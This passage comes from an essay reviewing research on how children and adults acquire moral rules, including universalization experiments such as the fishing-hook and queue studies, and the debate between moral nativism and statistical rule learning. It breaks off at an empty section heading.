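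Her rule also depends on harm she can see, and she may find sharing harder to judge. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 62 American four-year-olds to rate how bad various acts were. The children rated taking more chalk than another child as less bad than hitting and similar acts, and about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school. The researchers told half of the children that both children in the story had worked equally hard to carry the chalk outside, but this made no difference.

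Yucel and colleagues also asked 30 of the children Turiel's question, whether an act they had called bad would be all right if the teacher allowed it. About 70% said that acts such as hitting would still be wrong, 68% said the same about unfair sharing, and 64% about broken conventions. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. So the children treated hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas, as Turiel would expect, but most didn't think a teacher could cancel the rule about pyjamas. With so few children, this is weak evidence against Turiel, though an earlier study had the same result. It does suggest that the distinction between moral rules and conventions is less firm at four than textbooks imply.

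In a companion study, *The role of harm salience on children’s and adults’ perceptions of unfairness*, both four-year-olds and adults rated unfairness as more serious when the researchers emphasised the harm it caused. The children heard that the child who got less was sad, according to DeJong (2026), in *Unfairness isn’t morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases*, which announced both studies for Michigan State University. That headline overstates the results, because the children said that unfair sharing was bad and showed no consistent preference when the researchers asked whether it belonged with hitting or with pyjamas.

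Piaget could say that four-year-olds haven't yet played enough with their equals. An earlier study that Yucel and colleagues describe gives this some support, since six- and eight-year-olds rated unfairness as worse than breaking a convention, though not as bad as hitting. But most adults in the companion study grouped unfairness with conventions, even though they had had many more years of experience with equals.

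These results matter for universal principles because many acts that fail Kant's test, such as skipping one fare or taking one cup of coffee without paying, make nobody visibly sad. A learner whose moral judgments follow visible distress would have trouble with these cases and would need some other way to see what was wrong with them.

### When concern for strangers shrinks

Piaget and Mead both describe a child's moral concern as growing outwards from the people she knows, but *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it sometimes narrows as children develop.

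In one study, children aged five to ten in five countries heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over while a parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby. Younger children in every country thought any of the three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only the parent did. Older children in India and Japan generally still included friends and strangers, and those in Uganda were even more likely to do so than younger children. In another study, young American children cared less than older ones about how far away the bystander was. Children also tended to save two dogs rather than one person, while adults saved one person rather than a hundred dogs.

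Marshall and colleagues offer several explanations. Adults may tell small children to be kind to everyone, and then parents, teachers and peers may teach them narrower rules as they grow up. Younger children may also not realise what people give up to help others, or how hard it is to help someone on the other side of the world. If peers pass on the narrower rules, playing with equals could make a child's concern less universal.

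The review covers what children say people must do, but how they behave is less clear. Marshall and colleagues note that in some studies older children give strangers more stickers, or give up more of their own things to correct an unfair division. Apart from the study of bystanders, most of the research comes from rich Western countries. So we can't conclude that children simply become more selfish as they grow up.

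Wide concern is also different from universal reasoning. A young child who says that a bystander must help a woman because she "might have broken her leg" is responding to the woman's need. Older children often said that nobody had to help, because everyone gets to choose what to do. That principle applies to everyone, including the speaker, so it is at least as universal in form as the younger child's answer. It is very close to the principle of Kant's comfortable man, who leaves others alone and expects them to leave him alone. Kant would ask the older child whether she could will a world in which everyone walked past her when she had broken her own leg. Most ten-year-olds could understand this question, but the studies didn't include it.

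Children may therefore get better at stating general principles while becoming willing to help fewer people. If so, a model with a single progression from narrow to universal morality, like Kohlberg's, describes their development poorly.

### People who can't refuse to play

Cooperation among equals explains quite well the reciprocity between people who meet. If a boy changes the rules of marbles whenever he is losing, the others stop playing with him, and they can tell him why. They may let a new boy join because he has marbles and might be fun to play with, so cooperation can include strangers who are possible partners.

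Cooperation with equals explains much less about people who could never be partners. Suppose that the boys take a toddler's marbles and agree on a rule for sharing them. The players respect one another and may keep the rule scrupulously. The toddler isn't in the game, so he can't threaten to leave it. Moral musical chairs would protect him if someone included him, but the boys can play marbles well without doing so. The same applies to animals and to people who aren't born yet.

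Many boys would give the marbles back because the toddler was crying. Forbes and colleagues describe a German experiment in which five-year-olds could give a cereal bar to a child who wasn't there. Two other children, whom the experimenters had told to act selfishly, refused to share. The five-year-olds still gave the bar when they heard that the absent child was hungry. Helping someone who could do nothing for them, despite pressure from their peers, looks much more like sympathy than like an agreement between equals.

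The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello tries to combine sympathy and cooperation in one account. According to Forbes and colleagues, he holds that morality grew out of cooperation between people who needed each other, and that a morality of sympathy and personal relationships comes before an impartial one, both in human evolution and in each child's life. That order may be right, but it doesn't explain how children come to extend morality from their partners to strangers they will never cooperate with. Children who do this may have relied on sympathy, stories or adults' teaching.

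Piaget's account also depends on the players staying roughly equal. A boy who grows strong enough to win every fight no longer needs the others to agree, and can give orders as adults do. He might still play fairly out of habit, or because he now sees the rules as his own. The marbles interviews can't show which boys would keep playing fairly, because boys in Neuchâtel stopped playing marbles before they were old enough to have an adult's authority over the game.

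## Experiments on "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

Kohlberg credited people only with reasoning they could put into words, and by that measure universal reasoning developed last, if at all. Psychologists can also look for it in people's verdicts. They tell two groups stories that differ in one detail, which should matter only to someone who asks "What if everybody did that?", and compare the answers. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this with several thousand adults and about two hundred children in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). They chose unfamiliar cases that no existing rule covered, so participants who universalised had to work out what would happen if everyone did the same and couldn't just repeat a rule.

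### A better fishing hook

Most wrong acts are no use for testing universal-law reasoning, because simpler ways of judging condemn them too. Robbing someone at gunpoint, for example, harms him whether or not anyone else does the same. Levine and colleagues therefore used threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

Their main example is a lake where people fish. A new hook that catches far more fish comes on sale. If only one person uses it, that person gains and nobody else loses. If many people use it, the fish die out and everyone loses. Suppose John knows that nobody else is going to use the hook. The real effects of his using it give no reason to object, and the community has no rule against it. Anyone who still thinks he shouldn't use it is probably responding to what would happen if many people did.

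### Why it is all right to be a dentist

Taken literally, the test "What if everybody did that?" makes it wrong to be a dentist, because a society made up only of dentists would starve. An earlier conference abstract by the same group, *What if everybody did that?*, described universalising as working out what would happen if everyone "similarly situated" acted the same way. By 2020 the group had changed the question to "What if everyone felt free to do that?", drawing on the philosophers Derek Parfit and Thomas Pogge. The new question does not make dentistry wrong, because everyone already feels free to become a dentist and society survives, since few people want to.

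The answer to the new question depends on the number of interested parties, meaning people who would do the act if they felt morally free to. If a lake can sustain seven people using a new hook and only three want to, everyone can feel free to use it without depleting the fish. If ten want to, that freedom would empty the lake of fish, so none of them may use the hook, including the first.

The change also helps the traveller who likes the empty six o'clock tram. If everyone felt free to take it, most people would stay in bed and it would still be empty, so her maxim passes without any rewording.

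People still have to find the relevant description. Levine and colleagues ask whether the principle, when John uses the hook on 17 July, is that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. This is the problem of Singh's John Doe again. The participants evidently ignored the silly versions, but the experiments don't explain how. The stories made this easier by mentioning little besides the hook and the fish.

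### The model, with numbers

Levine and colleagues turn the idea into a formula for the probability that someone will call the act acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

$U(n)$ is how well things go for everyone when $n$ people use the hook, and $n_i$ is the number of interested parties. The formula compares a world where nobody uses the hook, because everyone feels bound not to, with a world where all the interested parties use it. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference in $U$ between these worlds affects the verdict, and $\beta$ sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. The formula is a logistic function, which turns a difference of any size into a probability between 0 and 1.

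To see how it works, give a healthy lake the value 1 and a dead lake the value 0, and suppose that the lake survives up to seven hooks. (This ignores the small gain to each person who uses one.) Let $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. If three people are interested, counting John, then $U(0)$ and $U(3)$ are both 1, and

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

If ten people are interested, $U(10)$ is 0, and

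$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2 - 1}} \approx 0.27.$$

So about 73% of people should accept John's hook in the first case and 27% in the second, although he does the same thing with the same results in both.

Someone who judges only by actual outcomes compares $U(0)$ with $U(1)$, because John will be the only one using the hook. The difference is 0 however many others are interested, so the formula gives 73% both times. Levine and colleagues also consider a pessimist, who assumes that everyone interested will end up using the hook and asks what difference John's would make. John's hook makes no difference if two others use it, because a third hook does no damage, or if nine others use it, because the lake is already dead. The pessimist would object only if John's hook were the eighth.

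### What adults thought of John

In the first of these experiments, participants read about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake for the summer. Using fewer than three of the new hooks would do no damage, but using more than seven would wipe out the fish by the end of the season. One of the holidaymakers, John, asks each of the others about the hook. In one version, none of them wants to use it, because they have enough fish and like to take their time. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it, but each has decided against it out of worry for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use it. 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else wanted to, compared with 44% when everyone did. Stories about gathering mushrooms and clams, hunting birds and trapping rabbits gave similar results.

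Participants could also have responded this way because they inferred a community norm against the hook, since nineteen people wanted to use it and held back. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept everyone's behaviour the same and varied only whether widespread use of the hook would harm the fish. In both versions, all the others would like to use the hook but keep to traditional methods out of personal commitment, and they don't know whether it endangers the fish. John's using one was acceptable to 51% of participants when more than five hooks would destroy the fish, and to 93% when no number of hooks would do any harm. A norm inferred from the neighbours' behaviour would be the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

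People also recognise the reason when someone offers it. Levine and colleagues gave participants four explanations of why various acts were wrong and asked which were convincing. For threshold problems, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, compared with 32% for the explanation that the act was unfair and 20% for the explanation that it had harmed someone. But they also accepted the universalising explanation in 52% of responses about acts such as hitting a person, where it is a strange reason to give. Accepting it from a list is therefore much weaker evidence than a change of verdict.

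### Is this Kant's test?

The hook story doesn't show what people object to in the imagined world. If everyone uses the hook, John can no longer catch extra fish, so his maxim defeats its own purpose, which makes it wrong on Korsgaard's practical reading. But the other fishermen suffer too, and participants may have objected for their sake.

To find out which it was, Levine and colleagues gave John a motorised tour boat. A new motor oil would increase his profits and those of the fishermen, but if too many people used it, the fish would die, ruining the fishermen without affecting the tours. John's maxim of using the oil to earn more from his tours therefore works as a law for everyone. Participants were still less likely to accept his using the oil when others' interest in it was high (42%) than when it was low (71%). The gap was about as large as in the fishing version.

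In a separate group that rated the consequences, 90% thought John would be at least as able to reach his goal if everyone used the oil, but only 14% thought the fishermen would be no worse off. Even in the original story, where John's maxim is supposed to defeat itself, 62% thought he would be at least as likely to reach his goal if everyone used the hook. Perhaps they imagined him catching plenty of fish before the lake was empty.

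So participants imagined that everyone had permission to act this way and asked how everyone would fare. That is not Kant's test on the practical reading, and it is much closer to Harrod's way of judging a rule. John's maxim would fail Kant's will test, as a defender of Kant might claim, only if John needed something from these people, and the tour boat does well without them. Levine and colleagues can't tell whether participants were asking which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to.

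The two tests also differ when nobody else is tempted. According to the model, John may use the hook if his neighbours don't want it. Suppose Kant's borrower lies to a lender so rich that he will never miss the money, in a town where nobody else would dream of lying. Letting all the interested parties act would do almost no harm, so the model would probably let him lie. The borrower still fails Kant's test, because if such lying were a universal law, the lender wouldn't believe his promise, even if nobody else in town needed money. Counting only interested parties avoids condemning the dentist, but it also makes the borrower's duty depend on what his neighbours want.

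Participants were also judging someone else and did not have to give up a hook themselves. The experiments can show that people use a procedure, but not that they would accept its result when that meant giving something up.

### How many people universalise?

The 32-percentage-point gap in the first experiment suggests that perhaps a third of participants were universalising. Levine and colleagues checked this by asking each person about John six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 others interested in the hook. For some participants the fish died out once seven people used the hook, and for others once thirteen did.

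Most people never changed their answer: 55% always found John's hook acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% varied their judgments, becoming much stricter around the point where the fish would die in their own version of the story. The formula fitted their answers well with the same $\tau$ and $\beta$ for both lakes. It fitted even better when Levine and colleagues replaced their own all-or-nothing values with another group's estimates of the damage. They fitted the formula only to the people whose answers varied, but that alone wouldn't produce the result, because careless answers would also vary but wouldn't become stricter at the right point.

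The 18% may have been judging by outcomes after all. About 15% of the people who estimated the damage thought even a single hook would do some, contrary to the story. Levine and colleagues also excluded half of the 700 people they recruited for this experiment because they failed questions about the story, so the 27% describes only people who understood and accepted its premises.

The 55% are harder to interpret. Some of them may never have thought about everyone using the hook. Others may have pictured the empty lake and decided it didn't matter because nobody else was going to use the hook, like the passenger who works out that free coffee fails the test and drinks it anyway. The experiment can't distinguish people who lack the procedure from people who don't think it applies to John.

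### Jimmy's stone

Levine and colleagues wrote simpler stories for children. In one, some children like to walk home along a path made of rocks, and Jimmy wants a rock for his collection. In the low-interest version, only Jimmy wants a rock. In the high-interest version, all the children have collections and would like a rock, but they have decided not to take any because they want the path to stay. Jimmy is alone when he takes his rock, so nobody will copy him and the path will survive.

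The researchers recruited children aged four to eleven on Boston Common and included 191 in the analysis. Each child was supposed to hear one story of each kind. When the researchers compared only the first story each child heard, children were more likely to say "okay" if Jimmy was the only one who wanted a rock. The difference was fairly small, but chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Adults who heard the same stories also found that version more acceptable, by a much larger margin.

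Most individual children didn't distinguish between the two stories. Of the 180 who judged both, 143 (79%) gave the same answer to both, with 74 saying "not okay" and 69 saying "okay". Another 26 accepted only the low-interest story, as universalising predicts, and 11 accepted only the high-interest one. If unrelated reasons produced these two mixed patterns about equally often, perhaps 15 of the 180 (26 minus 11) were universalising. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* reported that most of the children thought it wrong to take a rock if everyone wanted one and fine if only one child did, but only those 26 gave that pair of answers.

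The children also couldn't explain their judgments. "They can't introspect on their cognition and know what they're doing and why," the psychologist Sydney Levine told MIT News. They may still have used the test, since people can use it without being able to state it, but their inability to explain themselves makes it harder to know how they were reasoning.

Dislike of free riders might explain the result just as well. *In Defense of the Commons* found in six studies that children as young as four think badly of people who benefit from a common good without contributing to it, and will punish them. In the high-interest story, the others give up rocks they want, while Jimmy takes one and still has their path to walk on. In the low-interest story, nobody gives up anything. A child could therefore object to Jimmy in the high-interest story without imagining everyone taking a rock. The tour boat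 story counts against this explanation for adults, because John gains nothing from the fishermen's restraint, but the children weren't given a comparable story. Levine and colleagues also didn't test children with a path that could never run out, so they can't rule out that the children inferred a norm. They advise caution about this experiment.

A newer study makes the evidence less clear. In *Children's Cost-Benefit Analysis About Agents who Act for the Greater Good*, Finiasz, Shore and colleagues (2023) adapted the story about the path for 64 children aged six to nine and added one about a village where people hold up umbrellas to keep off the rain. The children learned that nothing bad happens if one person doesn't do his part, but that everyone suffers if too many don't. On a scale from 0 ("really not okay") to 3 ("really okay"), they gave an average rating of 2.09 to someone who was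 the only one not doing his part, and 1.16 to someone in a group large enough to cause the harm. Their answers didn't vary with age.

These children seem to have judged by what had actually happened, whereas someone who universalises should object to the lone defector before any harm is done. But the stories didn't say how many others wanted to defect. On average, the children expected between three and five and a half people out of ten to defect, and the stories showed the harm when six did. A child who used her own estimate might have concluded that everyone could feel free to defect without causing harm. This interpretation is generous to the children, since they were predicting what people would do, not what people would do if they felt free to defect.

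### What the absence of an age trend means

Levine and colleagues found no sign that children distinguished the two stories better as they got older. This fits both an innate ability and one learned early, since both accounts predict a difference at four and no great change afterwards. An innate ability could be in place by four and need only enough language to follow the story. Children could also have learned it by then, because a four-year-old has spent a good part of her life waiting for the slide, sharing toys and hearing adults ask what would happen if everyone did that.

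The experiment could also have missed a gradual improvement. The 185 first answers were spread over eight years of age and two versions of the story, so each group had only about a dozen children of each age.

If the children were universalising, the result is hard to reconcile with Piaget's theory as well as Kohlberg's. But it fits the idea that children learn from simpler experiences, well before the age of organised games, that some things run out if everyone takes some.

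### Getting out of line

The lake story told participants how many hooks would kill the fish, but in ordinary life people have to work out for themselves what would happen if everyone felt free to do something. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this without prompting. They made a video game in which eight characters queue to fetch water, and in each of 39 scenes one of them leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable this was.

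Kwon and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the queue by simulating all eight characters taking the shortest route to the water. The characters all get there faster than by queueing when there is a big pond on open ground, but they get in each other's way when there is one well at the end of a narrow path. The researchers also measured how the real queue-jumper affected everyone's waiting time.

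No participant condemned queue-jumping in every scene. In one scene, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This reduces the group's total waiting time and harms the others only slightly, but participants thought it was wrong, and in the simulation everyone did badly when all of them tried it. Over the 39 scenes, predictions based only on the action's actual effects already correlated well with the average ratings, at 0.84, and including the simulated outcome raised the correlation modestly to 0.89. When Kwon and colleagues analysed participants individually, the simulated outcome helped predict the ratings of 64% of them, compared with the 27% who had varied their answers about the lake.

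Some of those people may have been using a shortcut. Someone who knows from experience that pushing in at a narrow gap causes trouble could condemn it in this game without imagining eight people doing it at once, and her ratings would look the same as those of someone who did imagine it. Kwon and colleagues also found that when they asked a second group what would happen if everyone left the queue, the answers varied with how well things had gone for the one person who left.

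In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied queues at a deli, an airport and a single-person bathroom. They think universalising is probably slow, effortful reasoning because it requires a lot of information. If so, it would be surprising for four-year-olds to universalise, and more plausible that they use a learned shortcut. For example, a child might have noticed that trouble follows when everyone wants something and one person helps himself.

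No independent team seems to have repeated the lake experiments exactly. The closest to a replication is a preprint, *How universal is universalization?*, which tested 2,652 people in 20 countries using a video game that needed no language. Universalising played an important part in judgments about rule-breaking in every country, though its strength varied. Earlier participants had all been English speakers in the United States, so this result makes it much less likely that universalising is a local habit. It doesn't show that universalising is innate, because people everywhere share resources that can run out and could learn to universalise from that experience.

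### Universalising as a kind of agreement

If everyone could feel free to do something without bad results, everyone could presumably agree to allow it. For this reason, Le Pargneux's (2025) review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups universalising with two other ways of thinking about agreements. In virtual bargaining, you ask what you and the others would agree to if you could negotiate. In we-reasoning, you ask what "we" should do together. Contractualism is the view that morality consists of mutually beneficial agreements among rational agents, and psychologists have only recently begun to look for it in how people think.

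Le Pargneux points out that such agreements could matter in evolution but not in people's moral thinking, or the reverse. Evolution might have favoured people who made good partners without giving them any habit of imagining agreements. Or people might have come to judge roughly as negotiators would through learning and communication, with no help from evolution. So finding that adults universalise does not show how they came to do it.

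Unlike the lake experiments, the research on we-reasoning tests children's own behaviour. In one study that Le Pargneux describes, pairs of children played a game and the experimenters offered one child a bribe to leave. Five-year-olds were less likely to take the bribe if they had committed themselves to playing, even implicitly. In another, three- and five-year-olds protested less when a puppet asked their permission before it left the game. These children treated a commitment as binding and knew that the other party could release them from it. Le Pargneux warns that the samples are small and the results sometimes mixed. The commitments were also to a particular partner, whereas Jimmy had promised nobody anything.

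If moral judgments follow imagined bargains, they may favour people with more bargaining power. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman gave participants twelve scenarios in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant so that both could benefit. In one, colleagues sharing a taxi had to decide whom to drop off first. In five experiments, participants' moral judgments favoured the person who had less to lose if the two failed to agree, and so had more bargaining power.

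The tour boat case suggests that universalising works differently. John doesn't need the fish, so he would lose nothing if he and the fishermen failed to agree about the oil, and in a negotiation he could hold out for permission to use it. Participants counted the fishermen's losses against him anyway. Le Pargneux distinguishes agreements between self-interested people, as in Hobbes, from agreements between people who respect one another as equals, which he traces to Kant. Participants' judgments fit the second kind better. But they were judging someone else, and people in John's position might judge differently.

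## Innate moral grammar or statistical learning of rules

Some of the adults who judged the story of John's fishing hook drew a fine distinction between its two versions, though none of them had learned a rule about hooks. Moral nativists think people make such untaught distinctions all the time. They argue that children judge by distinctions nobody has taught them, so the distinctions must be innate. Their opponents think children can work them out from examples, using the same statistical learning that helps them learn what words mean. Both sides mostly discuss rules against things like hitting and stealing, but their arguments also bear on how a child could come to think that a rule binds everyone.

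### The argument from thin evidence

Nativists borrow their main argument from linguistics. English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short questions could conclude that she should always move the first "is". She would then turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake children hardly ever make. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few long questions to learn the right rule from them, so they must already expect rules to depend on a sentence's structure, not just its word order. This is called an argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

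Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, makes the same argument about morality. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five. Mikhail explains such verdicts by two legal rules that people know but cannot state. One prohibits intentional battery, meaning deliberately striking someone or handling him harmfully. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits a harm as a side effect that it would forbid as a means. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, but Mikhail starts from their verdicts and looks for the principles that would produce them, as a linguist does with sentences.

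Children seem to grasp some distinctions of this kind by age three or four, though their parents hardly ever explain them. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir are not nativists, but in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) they accept this part of the nativist argument, which the philosopher Susan Dwyer and her colleagues have made. They cite research on family conversations, which found that parents seldom stated moral rules to small children and mostly just said "no!" or "don't!" A child who hears "don't!" after hitting her brother could think the rule also covers accidents, or that it covers only brothers. Nativists conclude that she settles on the right rule because her mind already favours it.

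Mikhail claims only that his evidence, taken together, gives modest support to an innate moral faculty. Mahlmann (2023) defends a recent version of the view in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*. In *Is morality innate*, Jesse Prinz grants that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for innateness unpersuasive. Every society that lasts has to restrain violence, so people could have arrived at similar rules without inheriting them.

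The word "universal" in Mikhail's title means that all human beings share the grammar. It doesn't mean that the rules bind all rational beings, or that people find them by asking what would happen if everyone acted alike. Someone could be born with the principle of double effect and still not know how to test a maxim.

### Helpers and hinderers

An innate moral faculty might be detectable in babies. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes as it tried repeatedly to climb a hill and failed. One character then pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 26 of 28 chose the helper.

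Other researchers had mixed success in repeating this, so Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, Hamlin among them, organised a much larger attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and analysed data from 567. Among the infants who saw the struggling climber, 49% chose the helper. Among those who instead saw the characters push an inanimate object, 56% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

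This seriously weakens the best-known evidence for morality in infancy. Infants may still favour helpers in other scenes, or start to a little later, and a nativist can say that an innate faculty takes time to mature, as teeth do. But a delay also gives infants more time to learn. By their first birthday, most have hit somebody and seen how their family reacted. Even the 2007 result showed only that infants liked one character better than another, which doesn't require a rule about helping.

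### What a child can learn from missing examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has developed the most detailed alternative to moral grammar, first with colleagues in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) and then in his book *Rational Rules* (2021). He agrees with nativists that children make fine distinctions that adults rarely spell out. But he thinks children have more evidence than nativists suppose, because they can also learn from the absence of certain kinds of example.

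Suppose a girl's parents scold her three times about toys on the stairs, and each time she had put the toy there herself. The rule could be narrow and forbid her only to put toys on the stairs. Or it could be wide and also forbid her to leave a toy there that somebody else has dropped. Say the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and the wide rule covers those 4 and 8 more. If the scoldings are a random sample of violations, the probability of the examples *D* under a rule *h* is

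$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and size(*h*) is the number of kinds of case the rule covers. For the narrow rule this is $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, and for the wide rule it is $(1/12)^3 = 1/1728$. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 96% confident that she may walk past other people's toys, although nobody has told her so.

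According to the size principle, when two rules both fit the examples, the examples more strongly support the narrower one, and each further example multiplies its advantage. May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting less than six. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce them.

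Nichols uses the principle to explain why people distinguish doing harm from allowing it. He explains part of double effect in the same way, since the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. A boy may make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he may set off the fire alarm knowing that this will make her cry. If adults complain only about the first kind of case, he has reason to think the rule covers only harm he intends.

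The calculation assumes that the scoldings are a random sample, which is doubtful. Parents notice a child dropping a toy on the stairs more easily than they notice her walking past one. They would scold her mostly for dropping toys even if the rule were wide, so the missing examples would be little evidence that it was narrow. May objects that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning also has to explain how people acquire wide rules. Nichols can reply that people learn them from wider examples, as when a parent complains that the girl walked past a toy.

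### Learning invented rules

Nichols and his colleagues tested the idea by giving adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asking which other cases broke it too. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about these experiments, reports that when every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other people who caused such outcomes but not to people who failed to prevent them. The post calls the participants "rational" in the sense that applies to forming concepts, where it is wise not to generalise too far. That doesn't show that it is good for a moral rule to distinguish doing from allowing.

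However, people settled on the narrow rule after a single example, even though in the case of the toys one example favours that rule by only 3 to 1. They must have expected a rule against doing something before they saw any examples, as a nativist would predict. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learned this expectation because most of the rules they already know forbid doing something.

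The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of generalisation an overhypothesis. If you open several bags of marbles and each contains only one colour, you will expect the next bag to be all one colour too, and you will need to see only one marble to know which. Ayars and Nichols found that people form overhypotheses about rules. Participants who had learned several rules about preventing outcomes were more likely to interpret a new rule as being about preventing an outcome. So experience can change the expectation, although this doesn't prove that experience created it.

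Nativists can fairly reply that the girl on the stairs already has the concepts of an agent, a cause, an intention and a wrong, as well as the two candidate rules to choose between. Nichols doesn't try to explain where she got these. He shows how a child could learn such a rule, but nativists usually argue that children are unlikely to have learned it that way. The rules in his experiments are also much simpler than those that ordinary people apply to self-defence, provocation, honest mistakes or unreasonable risks. Both sides agree that a learner needs some built-in bias to generalise at all, but they disagree over whether any of it is specifically moral. The experiments with invented rules show at least that some distinctions don't require a moral bias.

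### "Everyone" or only "them"

Rules also differ in whom they bind and whom they protect. The rule against taking money out of the till binds everyone except cashiers. The Mbuti, a people of central Africa, reportedly thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists think people have a tribal bias and automatically take a group's customs to be rules for that group alone. Partington and colleagues tested whether people instead use evidence to decide how far a rule extends.

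In one experiment, 480 adults learned about an island, usually one where creatures called Hibbles and Glerks lived together. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said of each one, "This is against the rule." Participants had to say whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too. When the four came from a group that made up 20% of the islanders, 28% of participants said yes. This rose to 39% when the group was half the population, and to 48% when it was 80%. These answers make statistical sense because, if the rule applied to everyone, four offenders would be much less likely to all come from a small minority than from a large majority.

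Partington and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults. When the group they had seen breaking the rule was small, they confined the rule to that group in 33% of interpretable answers, compared with 18% when it was large. Most five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody in both cases, including a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. So the younger children, at least, showed no sign of tribal bias here.

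A learner who used the size principle with no other bias would hardly ever extend the rule to the other group. With four offenders all from a fifth of the population, the evidence favours the narrow rule by $5^4$, or 625, to 1. Yet 28% of adults and 52% of children extended the rule. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules. They suggest that this bias could be another overhypothesis, that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise.

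But a fixed bias doesn't fit their figures very well. If the share of inclusive answers reflects how likely adults thought the inclusive rule was, they must have initially favoured it by about 240 to 1 when the group was small, but by only about 2 to 1 when it was large. More likely, some participants took group size into account, while others never considered that a ban on ribbons might apply to only one of the groups.

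Even so, the need for some such bias follows from the mathematics. If all the offenders a learner sees belong to one group, a rule for that group will always fit the evidence better than a rule for everyone. If she sees both a Glerk and a Hibble corrected, she can rule out a ban on Glerks alone, but she still has evidence only about those two groups. Kant's "everyone" includes all rational beings, but a child normally sees only human beings corrected, so "every human being" will fit her evidence better than "every rational being". The more kinds of being the wider rule covers, the worse it will fit. She could reach Kant's conclusion only if she started with a strong preference for rules without boundaries, or used some kind of reasoning other than counting examples.

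### What people do and what people agree on

Children also infer rules when nobody has mentioned one. In earlier studies by Steven Roberts and colleagues, described by Partington and colleagues, children aged three to twelve heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most of them, across that age range, said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. In *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) told American children aged six to nine that a behaviour was common or uncommon. Across two studies with 234 children, hearing that a behaviour was common influenced what they thought people should do more than hearing that it was uncommon, except in matters of personal preference. But children who were asked for their opinions both before and after hearing this information did not consistently change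 them.

Copying what is common is often sensible, for instance when you don't know which side of an escalator to stand on, but it works badly for the cases Kant cared about. If nearly everyone on a tram line dodges the fare, a child who learns from what is common will conclude that dodging is fine, but the result of the universal-law test doesn't depend on how many people dodge.

People's agreement about a moral claim is a different kind of evidence from their behavior. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people use consensus to decide whether a moral claim is true for everybody or only relative to some standard. Participants were more likely to treat a claim as universally true if they heard that almost everyone accepts it than if they heard that a bare majority does. May reports that Nichols compares this with a child in Australia who learns that July is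 a winter month. She may assume that July is winter everywhere until she sees films in which people call it summer, which gives her reason to think that the season depends on where you are.

Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that this reasoning is sound only under substantial assumptions, including some about how independently people form their moral beliefs. If a hundred villagers all got their opinion of cousin marriage from the same priest, their agreement is little better evidence than his opinion alone. A child usually can't find out how her neighbours came to agree. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, suggest that people who call a moral claim objective may be showing that they won't tolerate disagreement about it, rather than weighing evidence.

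A claim can also be universally true without binding everyone. Even if people everywhere agreed that only the cashier may open the till, the rule would still be about cashiers. Consensus can persuade a learner that a rule holds regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but she still has to learn whom it applies to.

### Could the test be a rule about rules?

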